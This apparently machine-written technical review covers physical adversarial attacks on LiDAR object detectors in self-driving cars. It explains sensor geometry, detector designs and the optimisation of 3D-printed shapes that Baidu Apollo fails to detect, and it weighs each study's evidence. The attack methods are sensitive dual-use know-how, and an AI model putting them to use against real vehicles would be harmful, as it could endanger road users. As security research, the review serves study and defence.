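# Physical adversarial attacks on LiDAR object detection in driving

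## How a LiDAR detector turns laser returns into boxes

LiDAR, short for light detection and ranging, measures distance with pulses of laser light. Most self-driving cars carry at least one LiDAR, often a spinning unit on the roof. A neural network in the car takes in the LiDAR's measurements as a cloud of 3D points and outputs labelled boxes around nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. A physical adversarial attack changes something outside the software, such as the shape of an object or the light that reaches the sensor, so that the network misses a real object or reports one that is not there. Each attack exploits a particular step between the laser pulse and the box.

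### From a pulse to a point

A LiDAR fires a short infrared pulse and times the echo. Light travels at a constant speed *c*, so an echo that arrives after a time *t* comes from a surface at distance

*r* = *c t* / 2

where the 2 accounts for the trip out and back. A surface 30 m away answers after 200 nanoseconds, and a timing error of a single nanosecond moves the point by 15 cm. Guesmi and Shafique (2024), in *Navigating Threats*, a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, call this direct time-of-flight design the most common one.

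The sensor fires at predetermined vertical and horizontal angles and, instead of measuring direction, places each point at distance *r* along the beam it has just fired (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020, *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*). Every point it reports therefore lies on one of a fixed set of rays. Each point has three coordinates and an intensity, the strength of the returned light, which depends on the material as well as the distance. Only some detectors use intensity. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) hid cars by putting specially shaped objects on their roofs. They chose detector versions that ignore intensity because they were altering only shape.

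A sweep is one full rotation of the sensor and typically contains around 100,000 points (Yang, Luo and Urtasun, 2019, *PIXOR*). The car moves while the sensor turns, so the software first corrects the points for that movement (motion compensation).

A single pulse can produce more than one echo, for instance when part of it hits the edge of a car and the rest continues to a wall. Hau, Co and colleagues (2021) state in *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* that the LiDARs on self-driving cars keep only the strongest return in each direction by default. Under that setting, a false return replaces the true one if it is stronger. Carmakers can configure the sensor differently, so an attack that relies on this default may not work on every car.

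### Shadows and sparse evidence

A car blocks laser light, so anything hidden behind it returns no points. The simulator in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) reproduces this by keeping the first surface each beam meets and deleting the background points behind it. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) defines a LiDAR shadow as a region without measurements that arises from occlusion. The defence *Shadow-Catcher* (2020) computes the shadow's outline by tracing rays from the LiDAR past the object. With the sensor 2 m above a flat road, a panel 1.5 m high and 10 m away hides the ground behind it as far as 40 m from the sensor.

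Even an object in plain view may return very little. If the beams are Δθ apart horizontally and Δφ apart vertically (in radians), a flat target of width *w* and height *h* at distance *d* receives roughly

*N* ≈ (*w* / *d*Δθ) × (*h* / *d*Δφ)

points. Take the Velodyne VLP-16, the 16-beam sensor that Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tested. Its beams are 2 degrees apart vertically and between 0.1 and 0.4 degrees apart horizontally; 0.2 is a fair middle value. The back of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, seen from 10 m, spans about 51 beam positions across and four up, so it receives about 200 points. At 40 m it spans 13 across and one up. That leaves about a dozen points, all of them more or less in a single line.

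The number of points on an object falls with the square of the distance because the object spans fewer beams vertically and fewer measurements horizontally. A pedestrian 0.6 m wide and 1.7 m tall drops from about 80 points at 10 m to five at 40 m. Better sensors return more points, but the count still falls at the same rate. The survey by Guesmi and Shafique lists a 128-beam model with a 40-degree vertical field of view, which puts its beams about 0.3 degrees apart on average. With that sensor, a car at 40 m would get about 90 points. Partial occlusion reduces the count further. To be useful in traffic, a detector has to accept a handful of points as a car at least some of the time.

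### Adversarial examples and gradients

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, so that a trained model gives a wrong output. In their spoofing study Cao and colleagues start from a standard formula:

minimise ‖*x* − *x′*‖ subject to *M*(*x′*) = *y′* and *x′* ∈ *X*

Here *x* is the original input, *x′* the altered one, *M* the model and *y′* the output the attacker wants; the double bars denote the size of the change. For an attacker who wants to hide a car, *y′* is any list of boxes without that car. The set *X* contains the valid inputs. This barely restricts attacks on images, since almost any array of pixels is a possible image. Most of the difficulty with LiDAR is keeping *x′* in *X*, because a cloud of freely scattered points usually could not have come from a sensor.

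An attacker writes the goal as a loss, a number that shrinks as the model's output gets closer to *y′*, and then looks for changes to the input that reduce it. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the gradient of the loss, which shows which way to shift each input coordinate slightly to reduce the loss. A black-box attacker doesn't have the parameters, but the term is used in two ways. Tu and colleagues mean an attacker who can still query the detector as often as needed and see its outputs, while Sun and colleagues mean one who knows nothing about the model.

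White-box access does not guarantee a usable gradient, because a detector has to sort points into groups on the way to producing boxes, and each point is either in a group or not. A small shift usually leaves a point in its group, and a slightly larger one moves it to another. Where this sorting happens depends on the type of detector.

### Grids, pillars and points

Convolutional networks, the standard tool for images, require numbers on a regular grid, but a point cloud is an unordered list of points with empty space between most of them. Sun and colleagues divide detectors into bird's-eye-view, voxel-based and point-wise designs according to how they handle this mismatch.

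PIXOR uses a bird's-eye view of the scene. It divides a region reaching 70 m ahead and 40 m to either side into cells of 0.1 m, with 35 height slices stacked as image channels. Each cell holds a 1 if it contains any point and a 0 otherwise, and one further channel records reflectance. A 2D convolutional network turns this input into a coarser map of 200 by 175 pixels and predicts a box at each pixel, giving a confidence score and six numbers for heading, centre offset, width and length. The network does not output height, because Yang and colleagues assume that objects stand on the ground.

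The points disappear at the very first step. Moving a point by 2 cm inside its cell changes nothing, so the gradient with respect to its position is zero, and at the cell's edge the value jumps. Tu and colleagues therefore also attacked a variant of PIXOR with density voxels, in which every nearby point *p* contributes to the voxel centred at *v* according to its distance:

Σ (1 − |*pₓ* − *vₓ*|)(1 − |*p_y* − *v_y*|)(1 − |*p_z* − *v_z*|)

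A point at the centre of a voxel adds 1 to that voxel, and a point halfway between two neighbouring centres adds 0.5 to each. Moving a point slightly now changes these values slightly, and gradients reach the points again.

Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving platform with industrial users, also uses a top-down view of the points but relies more on hand-written rules. In the version that Cao and colleagues spoofed, the software first uses a high-definition map to remove points away from the road. It divides the remaining points into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and summarises each cell in eight numbers, including the point count, the maximum and mean height, and the intensity of the highest point. A network then estimates whether each cell belongs to an obstacle and where that obstacle's centre lies. Conventional code keeps cells with an "objectness" above 0.5, links them into clusters, drops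 clusters whose average confidence is below 0.1, fits boxes and tracks them from sweep to sweep. In their work on adversarial objects, Cao and colleagues point out that the hard assignment of points to cells gives the count and the maximum height piecewise zero gradients, and that the clustering after the network is not differentiable. To get around the first problem, they substituted a soft count, which spreads each point over the eight surrounding cells much as the density voxels do.

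In voxel-based designs, the network learns how to summarise each cell. Of these designs, the attack papers use *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) most. It divides the ground into 0.16 m squares and treats everything above each square as one vertical column, or pillar. Each point is described by nine numbers: its position and reflectance, its offset from the mean of the pillar's points, and its horizontal offset from the pillar's centre. A small network computes 64 features for every point and keeps only the largest value of each feature in the pillar. The resulting vectors form a flat "pseudo-image" for a 2D network, which adjusts preset boxes called anchors (for cars, 1.6 by 3.9 by 1.5 m, at two orientations).

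The gradient is only partly lost here. A point's coordinates go into the learned features, so a white-box attacker gets a gradient from any point that supplies the maximum value of at least one feature. The other points affect the output only through the mean of the pillar's points. Assigning points to pillars is still a discrete step, and if a pillar holds more than 100 points, the software keeps a random 100.

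*PointRCNN* (Shi, Wang and Li, 2018) does not use a grid. It computes a feature vector for each point from its neighbourhoods at several scales, then classifies the point as foreground (inside some object) or background. Every foreground point proposes a box, and at run time the 100 best proposals go on to a second stage. This stage gathers the points inside each slightly enlarged box, converts them to the box's own coordinates and corrects the box's position and score. Gradients propagate furthest in this design because coordinates enter the network directly. The remaining discrete steps are selecting which points count as inside a proposal and which proposals survive. A car close to the sensor has many points and so produces many proposals, all of which an attacker must suppress to hide it. That may be one reason why the detector families differ in how easily they fail.

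### Scoring a detector, and an attack

All of these detectors produce more boxes than there are objects. Two filters thin them out. A confidence threshold removes low-scoring proposals, and non-maximum suppression then keeps the best of any group that overlaps heavily. To decide whether a surviving box is correct, researchers compare it with the labelled one by intersection over union:

IoU = overlap of the two boxes / their combined extent

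measured in area (seen from above) or in volume. The usual requirement for cars is 0.7, which is stricter than it sounds. Slide a perfectly sized box along a car 3.9 m long and it fails once it is 0.7 m off; sideways, on a car 1.6 m wide, less than 0.3 m is enough. A "missed" car in these papers may be a car that the detector did report, a little out of place, and a real vehicle might well have braked for it.

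Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reported boxes that are correct. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Yang and colleagues broke down PIXOR's AP for cars by distance: 87.7% within 30 m, 60.1% from 30 to 50 m and 21.6% from 50 to 70 m. This decline occurs without any attacker and is expected, since more distant objects return fewer laser points.

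Attack success rate is a less settled measure, and rates from different papers are rarely directly comparable. Tu and colleagues count a success when the detector found the vehicle at IoU 0.7 before the attack but no longer does afterwards. For a spoofed vehicle, success means that the detector reports a box with enough confidence where there is no object. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, also count a success when a correctly classified object's confidence falls below 0.15. They complain that other studies inflate the rate by including objects that the detector had already missed before the attack. This is a fair worry, though Tu and colleagues' definition excludes such objects.

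Most attack papers from 2019 to 2021 test on KITTI, a set of road scenes with paired LiDAR and camera recordings. Researchers usually split its 7,481 labelled samples into 3,712 for training and 3,769 for validation. Newer work often uses nuScenes, a later driving dataset on which researchers compare detectors by mean average precision (mAP), the AP averaged over object classes.

### Detectors in 2026

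Since those papers, detector designs have changed more at the output stage than at the input stage. Chandorkar and colleagues report that grid-based methods have mostly outperformed the others on the standard benchmarks. Centre-based detection, which CenterPoint introduced, has replaced anchors. The network predicts a heatmap of the scene from above, and each peak is taken as the centre of an object. More recent designs replace this output stage with a transformer. In Chandorkar and colleagues' tests on nuScenes, PointPillars reaches an mAP of 35.9 and CenterPoint 58.0, compared with 66.9 for PillarNeSt, a modern pillar design, and 70.5 for FocalFormer3D, which combines voxels with a transformer.

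They class CenterPoint with the older models, but it is still in use. *FOMO-3D* (2026), a detector that combines cameras with LiDAR, uses a CenterPoint branch to process point clouds from the current sweep and the past few. Chandorkar and colleagues tested four detectors, not including PIXOR or PointRCNN, and all four begin by sorting points into voxels or pillars. They list this sorting among the non-differentiable steps that classical gradient attacks fail to account for.

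## What makes a perturbation physically realizable

The earliest attacks on networks that read point clouds skipped the sensor and edited the points. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, attacked PointNet, a network that takes the points of a single object and names the object. They took 250 computer models of things like chairs, bottles and aeroplanes, sampled 1,024 points from the surface of each, and tried to make PointNet give each one nine different wrong labels. For every pair of object and label they minimised

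*f*(*x′*) + λ *D*(*x*, *x′*)

where *f* stays above zero until the wrong label wins, *D* measures the size of the change, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Shifting the points slightly worked for all 2,250 pairs, as did leaving the original points in place and scattering new ones near them (51 or 88 on average, depending on the choice of *D*). Adding a single compact cluster of points worked 78.8% of the time, and adding three clusters worked 99.3% of the time. Xiang and colleagues ruled out deleting points so that the remaining points would still cover the object, though Tu and colleagues cite other researchers who removed the points that mattered most to the network. Xiang and colleagues left open how anyone could add scattered points to a real scene.

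### What a LiDAR can record

Tu and colleagues object that a LiDAR may be unable to produce such clouds because its beams are fixed. At a distance of 10 m, neighbouring beams of the VLP-16 are about 3.5 cm apart horizontally and 35 cm apart vertically. A point shifted 2 cm sideways lands between two beams, where the sensor takes no measurement, but a point shifted 2 cm nearer or farther stays on its beam, so a slightly dented surface could produce it. A LiDAR also cannot record a point added behind an opaque surface, because the beam stops at the surface. For the same reason, it could not produce even the unaltered clouds in Xiang and colleagues' experiments, whose points cover the far side of each object as well as the near side.

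For one beam, with the sensor at the origin, the condition is

*p* = *t r*, with *t* > 0 and *p* the first surface point that the beam meets

Here *r* is a unit vector along the beam, and *t* is now a distance, not an echo time. Cao and colleagues write the same condition as a minimisation of distance in their work on adversarial objects. A beam that hits nothing produces no point.

This condition takes away most of the attacker's freedom. A digital attacker with *n* points can choose 3*n* coordinates, while fixed beams leave only *n* distances to choose. A solid object also links those distances, because bending a surface to move one point usually moves its neighbours. The condition is an idealisation, because glass lets some light through and a mirror-like panel can send the beam to a different surface.

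A physically realizable perturbation need not be small. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on car sensors, sets separate requirements for a small distortion and for a valid signal. A sofa strapped to a car roof produces a valid signal, though the distortion may well be too large. Moving a single point 2 cm sideways is a small distortion but does not produce a valid signal.

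### From a shape to a set of points

The usual way to satisfy the ray condition is to alter a shape and compute the points from it. The shape is a mesh, a surface of flat triangles joined at their corners, or vertices. To find where a beam meets a triangle, Tu and colleagues use the Möller–Trumbore algorithm, a standard method from 1997. Any point in the plane of a triangle with vertices *a*, *b* and *c* has the form *a* + *u*(*b* − *a*) + *v*(*c* − *a*), and it lies inside the triangle if *u* and *v* are not negative and add up to 1 at most. The beam hits the plane where

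*t r* = *a* + *u*(*b* − *a*) + *v*(*c* − *a*)

That gives three equations, one per coordinate, for the three unknowns *t*, *u* and *v*. Writing *e₁* = *b* − *a*, *e₂* = *c* − *a* and *k* = *e₁* · (*r* × *e₂*), the solution is

*u* = −*a* · (*r* × *e₂*) / *k*

*v* = *r* · (*e₁* × *a*) / *k*

*t* = *e₂* · (*e₁* × *a*) / *k*

If *k* is zero, the beam runs parallel to the triangle. The renderer repeats the calculation for the triangles in a beam's path and keeps the smallest positive *t*.

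Take a beam pointing straight ahead, *r* = (1, 0, 0), and an upright triangle 10 m away with vertices *a* = (10, −1, −1), *b* = (10, 1, −1) and *c* = (10, 0, 1), in metres. The formulas give *u* = 1/4, *v* = 1/2 and *t* = 10, so the sensor reports the point (10, 0, 0). Now push the top vertex *c* back by 20 cm. The values of *u* and *v* stay the same, *t* becomes 10.1, and the point moves back 10 cm along the beam. Slide *c* 40 cm to the side instead and the point does not move at all, because the triangle is still in the same plane. In general, if a vertex moves by a small displacement *d*, the point moves along its beam by about

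*w* (*n* · *d*) / (*n* · *r*)

where *n* is perpendicular to the triangle and *w* is the vertex's share in the hit point (*v* = 1/2 for *c* in the example). Only movement out of the triangle's plane counts, and it counts for more where the beam strikes at a shallow angle.

This formula is the gradient that a white-box attacker needs to reshape an object, but the gradient at the starting position does not account for what happens at the edges. If *c* slides more than 1 m to the side, *u* or 1 − *u* − *v* turns negative, the beam misses, and the point jumps to whatever is behind, perhaps tens of metres away.

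### Putting the object into a recorded scene

Attackers rarely simulate a whole street. They render one object into a recorded sweep, and for that they need the directions of the beams. Cao and colleagues took them from the recording, by dividing each recorded point *p′* by its distance from the sensor:

*r* = *p′* / ‖*p′*‖

Each beam then has up to two candidate points, the recorded one and the one on the new object, and the renderer keeps the nearer. This removes background points hidden behind the object. It also removes mesh points below the road, because the recorded ground point is nearer.

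Cao and colleagues preferred recorded beam directions because these carry the noise and fluctuation of a real sensor. But a beam that returned nothing has no recorded direction, so the part of an object that sticks up against open sky would get no points, although a real sensor would record some. The paper is also unclear about which scanner the beams came from. It names a Riegl VMX-1HA in one place and a Velodyne HDL-64E in another.

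Tu and colleagues instead generated beams from the specifications of the HDL-64E, the sensor used to record KITTI. They then describe taking the union of the rendered points and the original ones. A plain union would keep background points that the added object should block, giving some beams two points. This probably matters little for an object on a car roof, because the leftover points mostly belong to things well behind the car.

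An object on a roof receives few LiDAR points. In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the vertical spacing of the HDL-64E's lines at about 0.4 degrees and use only the top ten lines for objects on roofs. At 20 m those lines are 14 cm apart, so only three or four of them hit an object half a metre tall. They also set the reflectivity of every point to zero, because reported values vary widely between sensors. This isolates the effect of shape but leaves the effect of the object's material untested.

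### Matter, light and the pose estimate

An attacker can also send false light to the sensor, or corrupt the car's estimate of its own position and orientation (its pose). Allowing for both, the point from beam *i* reaches the detector as

*pᵢ* = *Tᵢ*(*tᵢ rᵢ*)

where *Tᵢ* is the shift and rotation that motion compensation applies to that beam. A perturbation is physically realizable if some arrangement of matter, light or sensor error could produce the altered values of *tᵢ* and *Tᵢ*. The directions *rᵢ* remain the sensor's own.

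Physical objects change *tᵢ*, and any opaque solid automatically satisfies the first-surface rule. The attacker does not have to design a shape. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes earlier work in which common objects, placed at computed positions near a vehicle, prevented its detection.

An attack with light also changes *tᵢ*, but a false echo can put a point where there is no surface, or behind one. Hau and colleagues use this to inject points behind a target, which no solid object could do. The attacker can still place points only along the beam directions, but is limited by the laser equipment instead of the first-surface rule. A realizable false point can therefore still look wrong, and CARLO, a defence by Sun and colleagues, uses occlusion to find such anomalies.

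Pose errors change *Tᵢ* but leave every *tᵢ* correct. Li, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation*, give the example of a car moving at 30 m/s whose LiDAR turns 20 times a second, so the sensor travels 1.5 m during one sweep. The software compensates by moving each packet of points, which covers one sector of the sweep, according to its estimate of the car's position at that moment. A 30 cm error in the estimate for one packet shifts all its points by 30 cm. After compensation, the points no longer have to lie on straight lines from any single position, so the ray condition applies to the raw measurements and not to the finished cloud.

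Modas and colleagues instead classify physical attacks by whether the attacker uses a device, an object or a patch such as a sticker. This puts a laser and a satellite-navigation spoofer in the same class, although the laser changes distances and the spoofer changes poses.

### Possible, makeable, robust and practical

Even if some object could produce a given point cloud, an attacker may not be able to manufacture that object. In *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*, Tsai, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested how well an attack on PointNet++ survives being turned into a surface. They shifted the points of an object, rebuilt a closed surface from them, and sampled new points from that surface. For cars, the shifted points changed the label in 100% of trials. Points sampled from the rebuilt surface still changed it in 95.31% of trials when the researchers picked those closest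 to the shifted points, but in only 18.12% when they picked points at random. The random-sampling figure is more relevant because an attacker cannot choose where a LiDAR's beams land. The loss varied a great deal with shape. Under random sampling, the success rate stayed near 90% for aeroplanes and bottles but fell to about 16% for monitors.

Tsai and colleagues printed ten objects and scanned them, and seven still fooled the network. The attack mostly failed on complex shapes, where the scanner lost many points, and on hollow ones such as bowls. This test is evidence only about whether the perturbations survive manufacture, because the network classified isolated objects and the scans came from a 3D scanner rather than a vehicle's LiDAR.

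Attacks that optimise a mesh usually limit its size and penalise rough surfaces so that it can be manufactured. Cheng and colleagues consider these constraints inadequate, and a smooth mesh of modest size can indeed still pass through itself.

A well-made object also has to work from more than one viewpoint. If the car moves a metre between sweeps, nearly every beam strikes a different spot, and an object that depends on beams hitting a few exact points stops working. Attackers therefore optimise the object over many positions and angles at once, as Cao and colleagues did for the one they printed.

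A perturbation can be physically possible but impractical on a road. Xiang and colleagues added miniature aeroplanes, among other shapes, to represent small drones hovering around the target, but it is hard to imagine anyone keeping three drones in formation around a moving car. Tu and colleagues chose roof cargo partly because people already carry canoes and furniture that way. They doubt that lasers are as convenient, since the equipment is harder to set up and it is difficult to keep false points consistent while the sensor moves.

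### Four grades of evidence

Papers use the word "physical" for anything from a ray-casting formula to a test drive. Four grades keep these apart.

| Grade | What the researchers did | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained digital | Edited the points freely | Whether any sensor could record the result |
| Simulated under physical constraints | Computed the points from a model of beams and surfaces, of a laser's limits or of pose errors | Whether the model matches real equipment |
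| Demonstrated on a bench | Produced the perturbation with a real object or device and recorded it with a real sensor under controlled, stationary conditions | Whether it survives motion, distance and weather |
| Demonstrated with a moving vehicle | Recorded the perturbation from a vehicle in motion, or on a sensor tracking one, and ran the detector on the recording | Whether it works with other roads, sensors and detectors |

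Each claim in a paper gets its own grade, because researchers may show in a bench test that a laser can add points, but show only in simulation that those points make a detector report a car.

Cheng and colleagues divide their tests into recorded datasets, a driving simulator and limited real-world trials. This report counts the first two as simulation, because a model computes the object's points in both. They leave real-world trials out of their formal protocol as too costly and too hard to standardise, and argue that simulation can stand in for them. Their supporting experiment, with a printed object on a small car, is weak evidence for this general claim because it is small and they report no success rate for it.

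### Two hard cases

Cao and colleagues measured how a laser could spoof a VLP-16 LiDAR and found that the false points covered only about 8 degrees horizontally. At 5 m, where they wanted the false obstacle, that is about 70 cm, less than half the width of a car. They used the measured limits to define which changes to the point cloud were permitted, then ran an optimiser within those limits to find points that Apollo would detect as an obstacle. The comparison table in Modas and colleagues' survey does not list this study as having a physical evaluation.

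The attack still counts as physically realizable if the laser can produce every pattern in the permitted set. The measurements don't by themselves establish this, because a laser that can place 20 points somewhere within 8 degrees may not be able to place them at the exact positions the optimiser computes. Bench tests support the false points, while the evidence for the false obstacle comes from simulation under physical constraints.

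Li and colleagues' attack on the pose estimate is harder to classify as physically realizable or not. The nuScenes sweeps come already corrected for motion, so Li and colleagues first had to put the distortion back. They cut each sweep into packets, interpolated the car's pose between two recorded poses, and moved each packet to the coordinate frame in which the sensor would have captured it. Then they corrected the sweep again with slightly wrong poses, which they chose by following the gradient of the detector's loss.

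The paper calls the attack physically realizable because satellite navigation can be spoofed, and cites earlier demonstrations on practical systems. A car that combines several position sources is expected to filter out errors of a metre or more, so the attack relies on errors of some tens of centimetres. The basic version is also hard to time, because every packet gets its own error and, at 20 sweeps a second, the whole sequence has to fit into 50 milliseconds. A second version is more plausible because its position error follows a smooth cubic curve over time.

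Some sensor error could produce these poses, so the attack meets the definition. Its evidence is of the same grade as that for the false obstacle, simulation under physical constraints, but the constraints have weaker support. Cao and colleagues measured their limits on a real sensor, whereas Li and colleagues justify theirs by how navigation systems generally behave. Bench evidence would require attacking a real receiver and showing that it gives the car's software the specific error the optimiser chose.

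## Objects shaped to escape detection

A solid object in a car's lane normally returns laser points whatever its shape. Cao and colleagues looked for a shape that Baidu Apollo would fail to detect despite receiving its laser points. Their method, LiDAR-Adv, starts with a cube with 50 or 75 cm edges and moves its mesh vertices until Apollo 2.0 reports no obstacle or the wrong type of obstacle.

### From a mesh to a missing obstacle

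LiDAR-Adv treats everything between the mesh and the network's output as a single function:

*F*(*S*) = *M*(Φ(*R*(*S*)))

*S* is the mesh. The renderer *R* uses about 2,000 horizontal and 60 vertical beam directions, Φ computes Apollo's eight features for each grid cell, and *M* is the network. A gradient can reach the mesh only if a small change to the mesh still affects the output after all three steps.

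According to Apollo's documentation, *3D Obstacle Perception*, the grid extends 60 m from the sensor in each direction. It has 512 cells along each side, so each cell is about 23 cm wide. A 50 cm cube is about two cells wide, so the network has to recognise it from a handful of cells.

Cao and colleagues lower positiveness, the confidence score that the network gives each cell, and rely on the threshold in Apollo's clustering code to delete the object. They leave that code out of the gradient calculation.

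### A count with a gradient

Little gradient passes back through Φ, because Apollo's point count stays the same while a point moves within its cell, and the cell's maximum height changes only when its highest point moves up or down. A point can only move along its beam, and the beams that reach an object several metres ahead are much closer to horizontal than vertical, so points move mostly horizontally.

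Cao and colleagues instead use a soft count, which has several versions. The first, trilinear interpolation, weights each point by its distance from the cell centres, as in the PIXOR variant's density voxels.

Along one direction, a point 0.3 of a cell width from the centre of cell A, on the side facing cell B, is 0.7 of a cell width from the centre of B. Its soft counts are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. If the point moves a tenth of a cell width towards B, they become 0.6 and 0.4, while the true counts stay at 1 and 0. This restores the gradient, but the network now receives numbers that Apollo would never produce. Cao and colleagues found that these errors made it harder to transfer an object from the approximation to the real software.

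The errors are larger in three dimensions because the weights for the three axes are multiplied together. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by an overlapping team, gives the example of a point that is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 of a cell width from its cell's centre along the three axes. Its own cell receives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, about half the correct value.

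The second version uses a hyperbolic tangent, a smooth curve that is nearly flat except for one steep step. If *a* is the distance from a cell's centre in cell widths, the weight in one direction is

½ − ½ tanh(μ(*a* − ½)), with μ = 20

The step is now at the cell's edge, where the true count changes. The three versions compare as follows for the point between A and B.

| | Count in A | Count in B | Change in A's count per cell width moved towards B |
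|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trilinear | 0.7 | 0.3 | −1 |
| Tanh | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | −0.013 |

The tanh version is far more accurate, but at this point its gradient is about 75 times weaker. At the cell's edge it is ten times stronger than the trilinear one. In effect, the optimiser gets its information mainly from points that are about to change cells. A third version mixes the tanh curve with a linear distance, and a parameter sets the balance between accuracy and usable gradients. (The 2019 paper prints the offset in the tanh formula as 1 where the 2021 paper has half a cell. With an offset of 1, the example point would count fully in both cells, so this is probably a misprint.)

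The other features follow from the soft counts. Suppose a column of cells has layers at heights *T₁*, *T₂* and so on, with soft counts *G₁*, *G₂* and so on. The mean height is

Σ *Gₚ Tₚ* / (Σ *Gₚ* + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A point with 0.7 of its weight in layer 2 and 0.3 in layer 3 has a mean height of 2.3 layers. For the maximum height, LiDAR-Adv takes the highest layer with a positive count. Whether a count is positive is again a yes-or-no question without a useful gradient, so when computing gradients the method substitutes the count itself for the answer.

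### What the optimiser minimises

The full loss is an attack term plus λ times a shape term, with λ = 0.003. When the goal is to hide the object, the attack term is the positiveness of the cells inside the object's box.

To change the label, the object has to remain detectable. The brackets in the published formula do not balance, but the most natural reading is

(score of the true label − score of the target label) × positiveness

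Until the target label is ahead, the first factor of the product is positive, so the optimiser can also lower the loss by making the object disappear instead of changing its label. Once the target label is ahead, the factor is negative, and raising positiveness lowers the loss further. Cao and colleagues nevertheless changed the label in 75% of cases: 100% for objects that began as spheres, 75% for cubes and tetrahedra, and 50% for cylinders. They tried four target labels and, judging by the round percentages, probably ran one trial for each combination of shape and label. In one case Apollo reported the object as a pedestrian.

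The shape term is

Σᵢ Σ_q ‖Δ*vᵢ* − Δ*v_q*‖² + β Σᵢ ‖Δ*vᵢ*‖²

Here Δ*vᵢ* is the displacement of vertex *i* from its place on the original cube, *q* runs over its neighbours, and β weights the second sum against the first. The first sum penalises spikes. If one vertex moves out by 2 cm while its six neighbours stay still, this sum is 48 cm², because each pair counts twice. The first sum is zero if the whole mesh moves together, so the second sum limits the overall movement.

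To make one object work from several viewpoints, LiDAR-Adv minimises the average loss over many positions and orientations.

The black-box version uses an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients. It adds random noise to every vertex to produce 500 candidate meshes, keeps the five with the lowest loss, makes 500 new ones from those, and repeats. This doesn't require soft counts, but scoring each candidate does require the positiveness of individual cells, even after Apollo has discarded the obstacle. Those values are easy to get from open-source software, but someone watching a car from outside would not have them.

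### Results in simulation

Cao and colleagues tested a 50 cm object and a 75 cm object, each in 45 combinations of position and orientation. LiDAR-Adv, their gradient-based attack, hid the smaller object in 32 of them (71%) and the larger in 23 (51%). Their evolution-based attack hid the objects in 28 (62%) and 16 (36%). The larger object is probably harder to hide because it returns more points. At the same distance, 2.25 times as many beams hit a 75 cm face as a 50 cm one. LiDAR-Adv's lead of four poses at 50 cm and seven at 75 cm could easily be chance with 45 trials per size.

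The 2021 paper by Cao and colleagues, who designed objects to escape camera and LiDAR detection together, gives better evidence for the soft counts. They let each vertex of a traffic cone move by at most 2 cm along each axis and rendered the cone 7 m ahead of the car in 100 KITTI scenes. Optimizing the shape with gradients hid the cone in all 100 scenes. A genetic algorithm, another kind of evolutionary search, succeeded in 9, even with twice as many objects tried, and random noise of a similar size succeeded in 8. The gap between gradients and evolutionary search is much wider than in 2019, perhaps because the limits on the shape were tighter and the object also had to fool the camera. Gradients seem to matter most when the attacker can change the shape only slightly.

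Optimising over several poses also helped. A single LiDAR-Adv object went undetected at all nine points of a grid one metre across, and another at every tested angle within 10 degrees of straight ahead. Cao and colleagues report success rates between 80% and 100% for poses not used in the optimisation. But these poses cover very little of a real approach, since a car travelling at 36 km/h moves a metre between sweeps if the LiDAR turns ten times a second. The 2021 cones covered distances from 5 to 35 m, with average success above 95%, compared with about 80% for cones optimised without varying the pose.

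### The printed object

Cao and colleagues 3D-printed one of the 2019 objects at full size, put it on a road and drove past with a Velodyne HDL-64E on the car. They then ran Apollo on the recordings, and it missed the object in all 36 frames. In a second drive with an ordinary box of the same size in the same place, Apollo detected the box in 12 of 18 frames. The number of frames differed because the car's speed did.

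This evidence comes from a moving vehicle, the highest of the four grades, and the difference is too large to dismiss. If frames were independent and Apollo were as likely to detect the printed object as the box, 36 misses in a row would be nearly impossible. But consecutive frames from one drive show nearly the same scene, so they are not independent. The test in effect compares two drives, which were made at different speeds.

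The box is a weak control because Apollo missed it in a third of the frames. An object of this size was already near the limit of what the detector could find, so it was easier to hide than an object Apollo detects every time. If the box and the printed object were made of different materials, that could also have contributed, since two of Apollo's eight cell features measure reflected intensity. A plain cube printed in the same plastic would have separated the effects of shape and material.

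The 2021 paper reports a similar test with a better control. Cao and colleagues recorded a 75 cm box and a printed adversarial cube from the front and the left, again with an HDL-64E, and ran the LiDAR model from Apollo 2.5. The model detected the box in 84 of 99 frames and the adversarial cube in 1 of 108. This makes it much less likely that the 2019 finding was a chance result from one drive, but it is not an independent replication, because the teams overlap and the tests may have shared equipment or even the printed object. Both tests also used the same family of detector, and the 2021 team chose a rarely used road with no other traffic.

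Frame counts also don't show what Apollo's tracker would have done. Cao and colleagues optimised the 2019 object on single frames and treated attacks across several frames as a problem of robustness to movement. But Apollo tracks obstacles over time and combines label probabilities along an object's path to reduce label switching, so a wrong label in a few frames might not last. If Apollo misses an object in every frame, the tracker has no detections to follow, which makes the drive-by result more worrying than the label changes.

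Tu and colleagues criticised LiDAR-Adv for learning its shapes on a few specific frames and for using a small in-house dataset of a few hundred frames. The criticism is fair for the simulated results, because an object can escape detection in many poses and still depend on the background of one recorded scene. The drives with a real car partly address this, because the car approached the object from positions and angles that no one had selected in advance.

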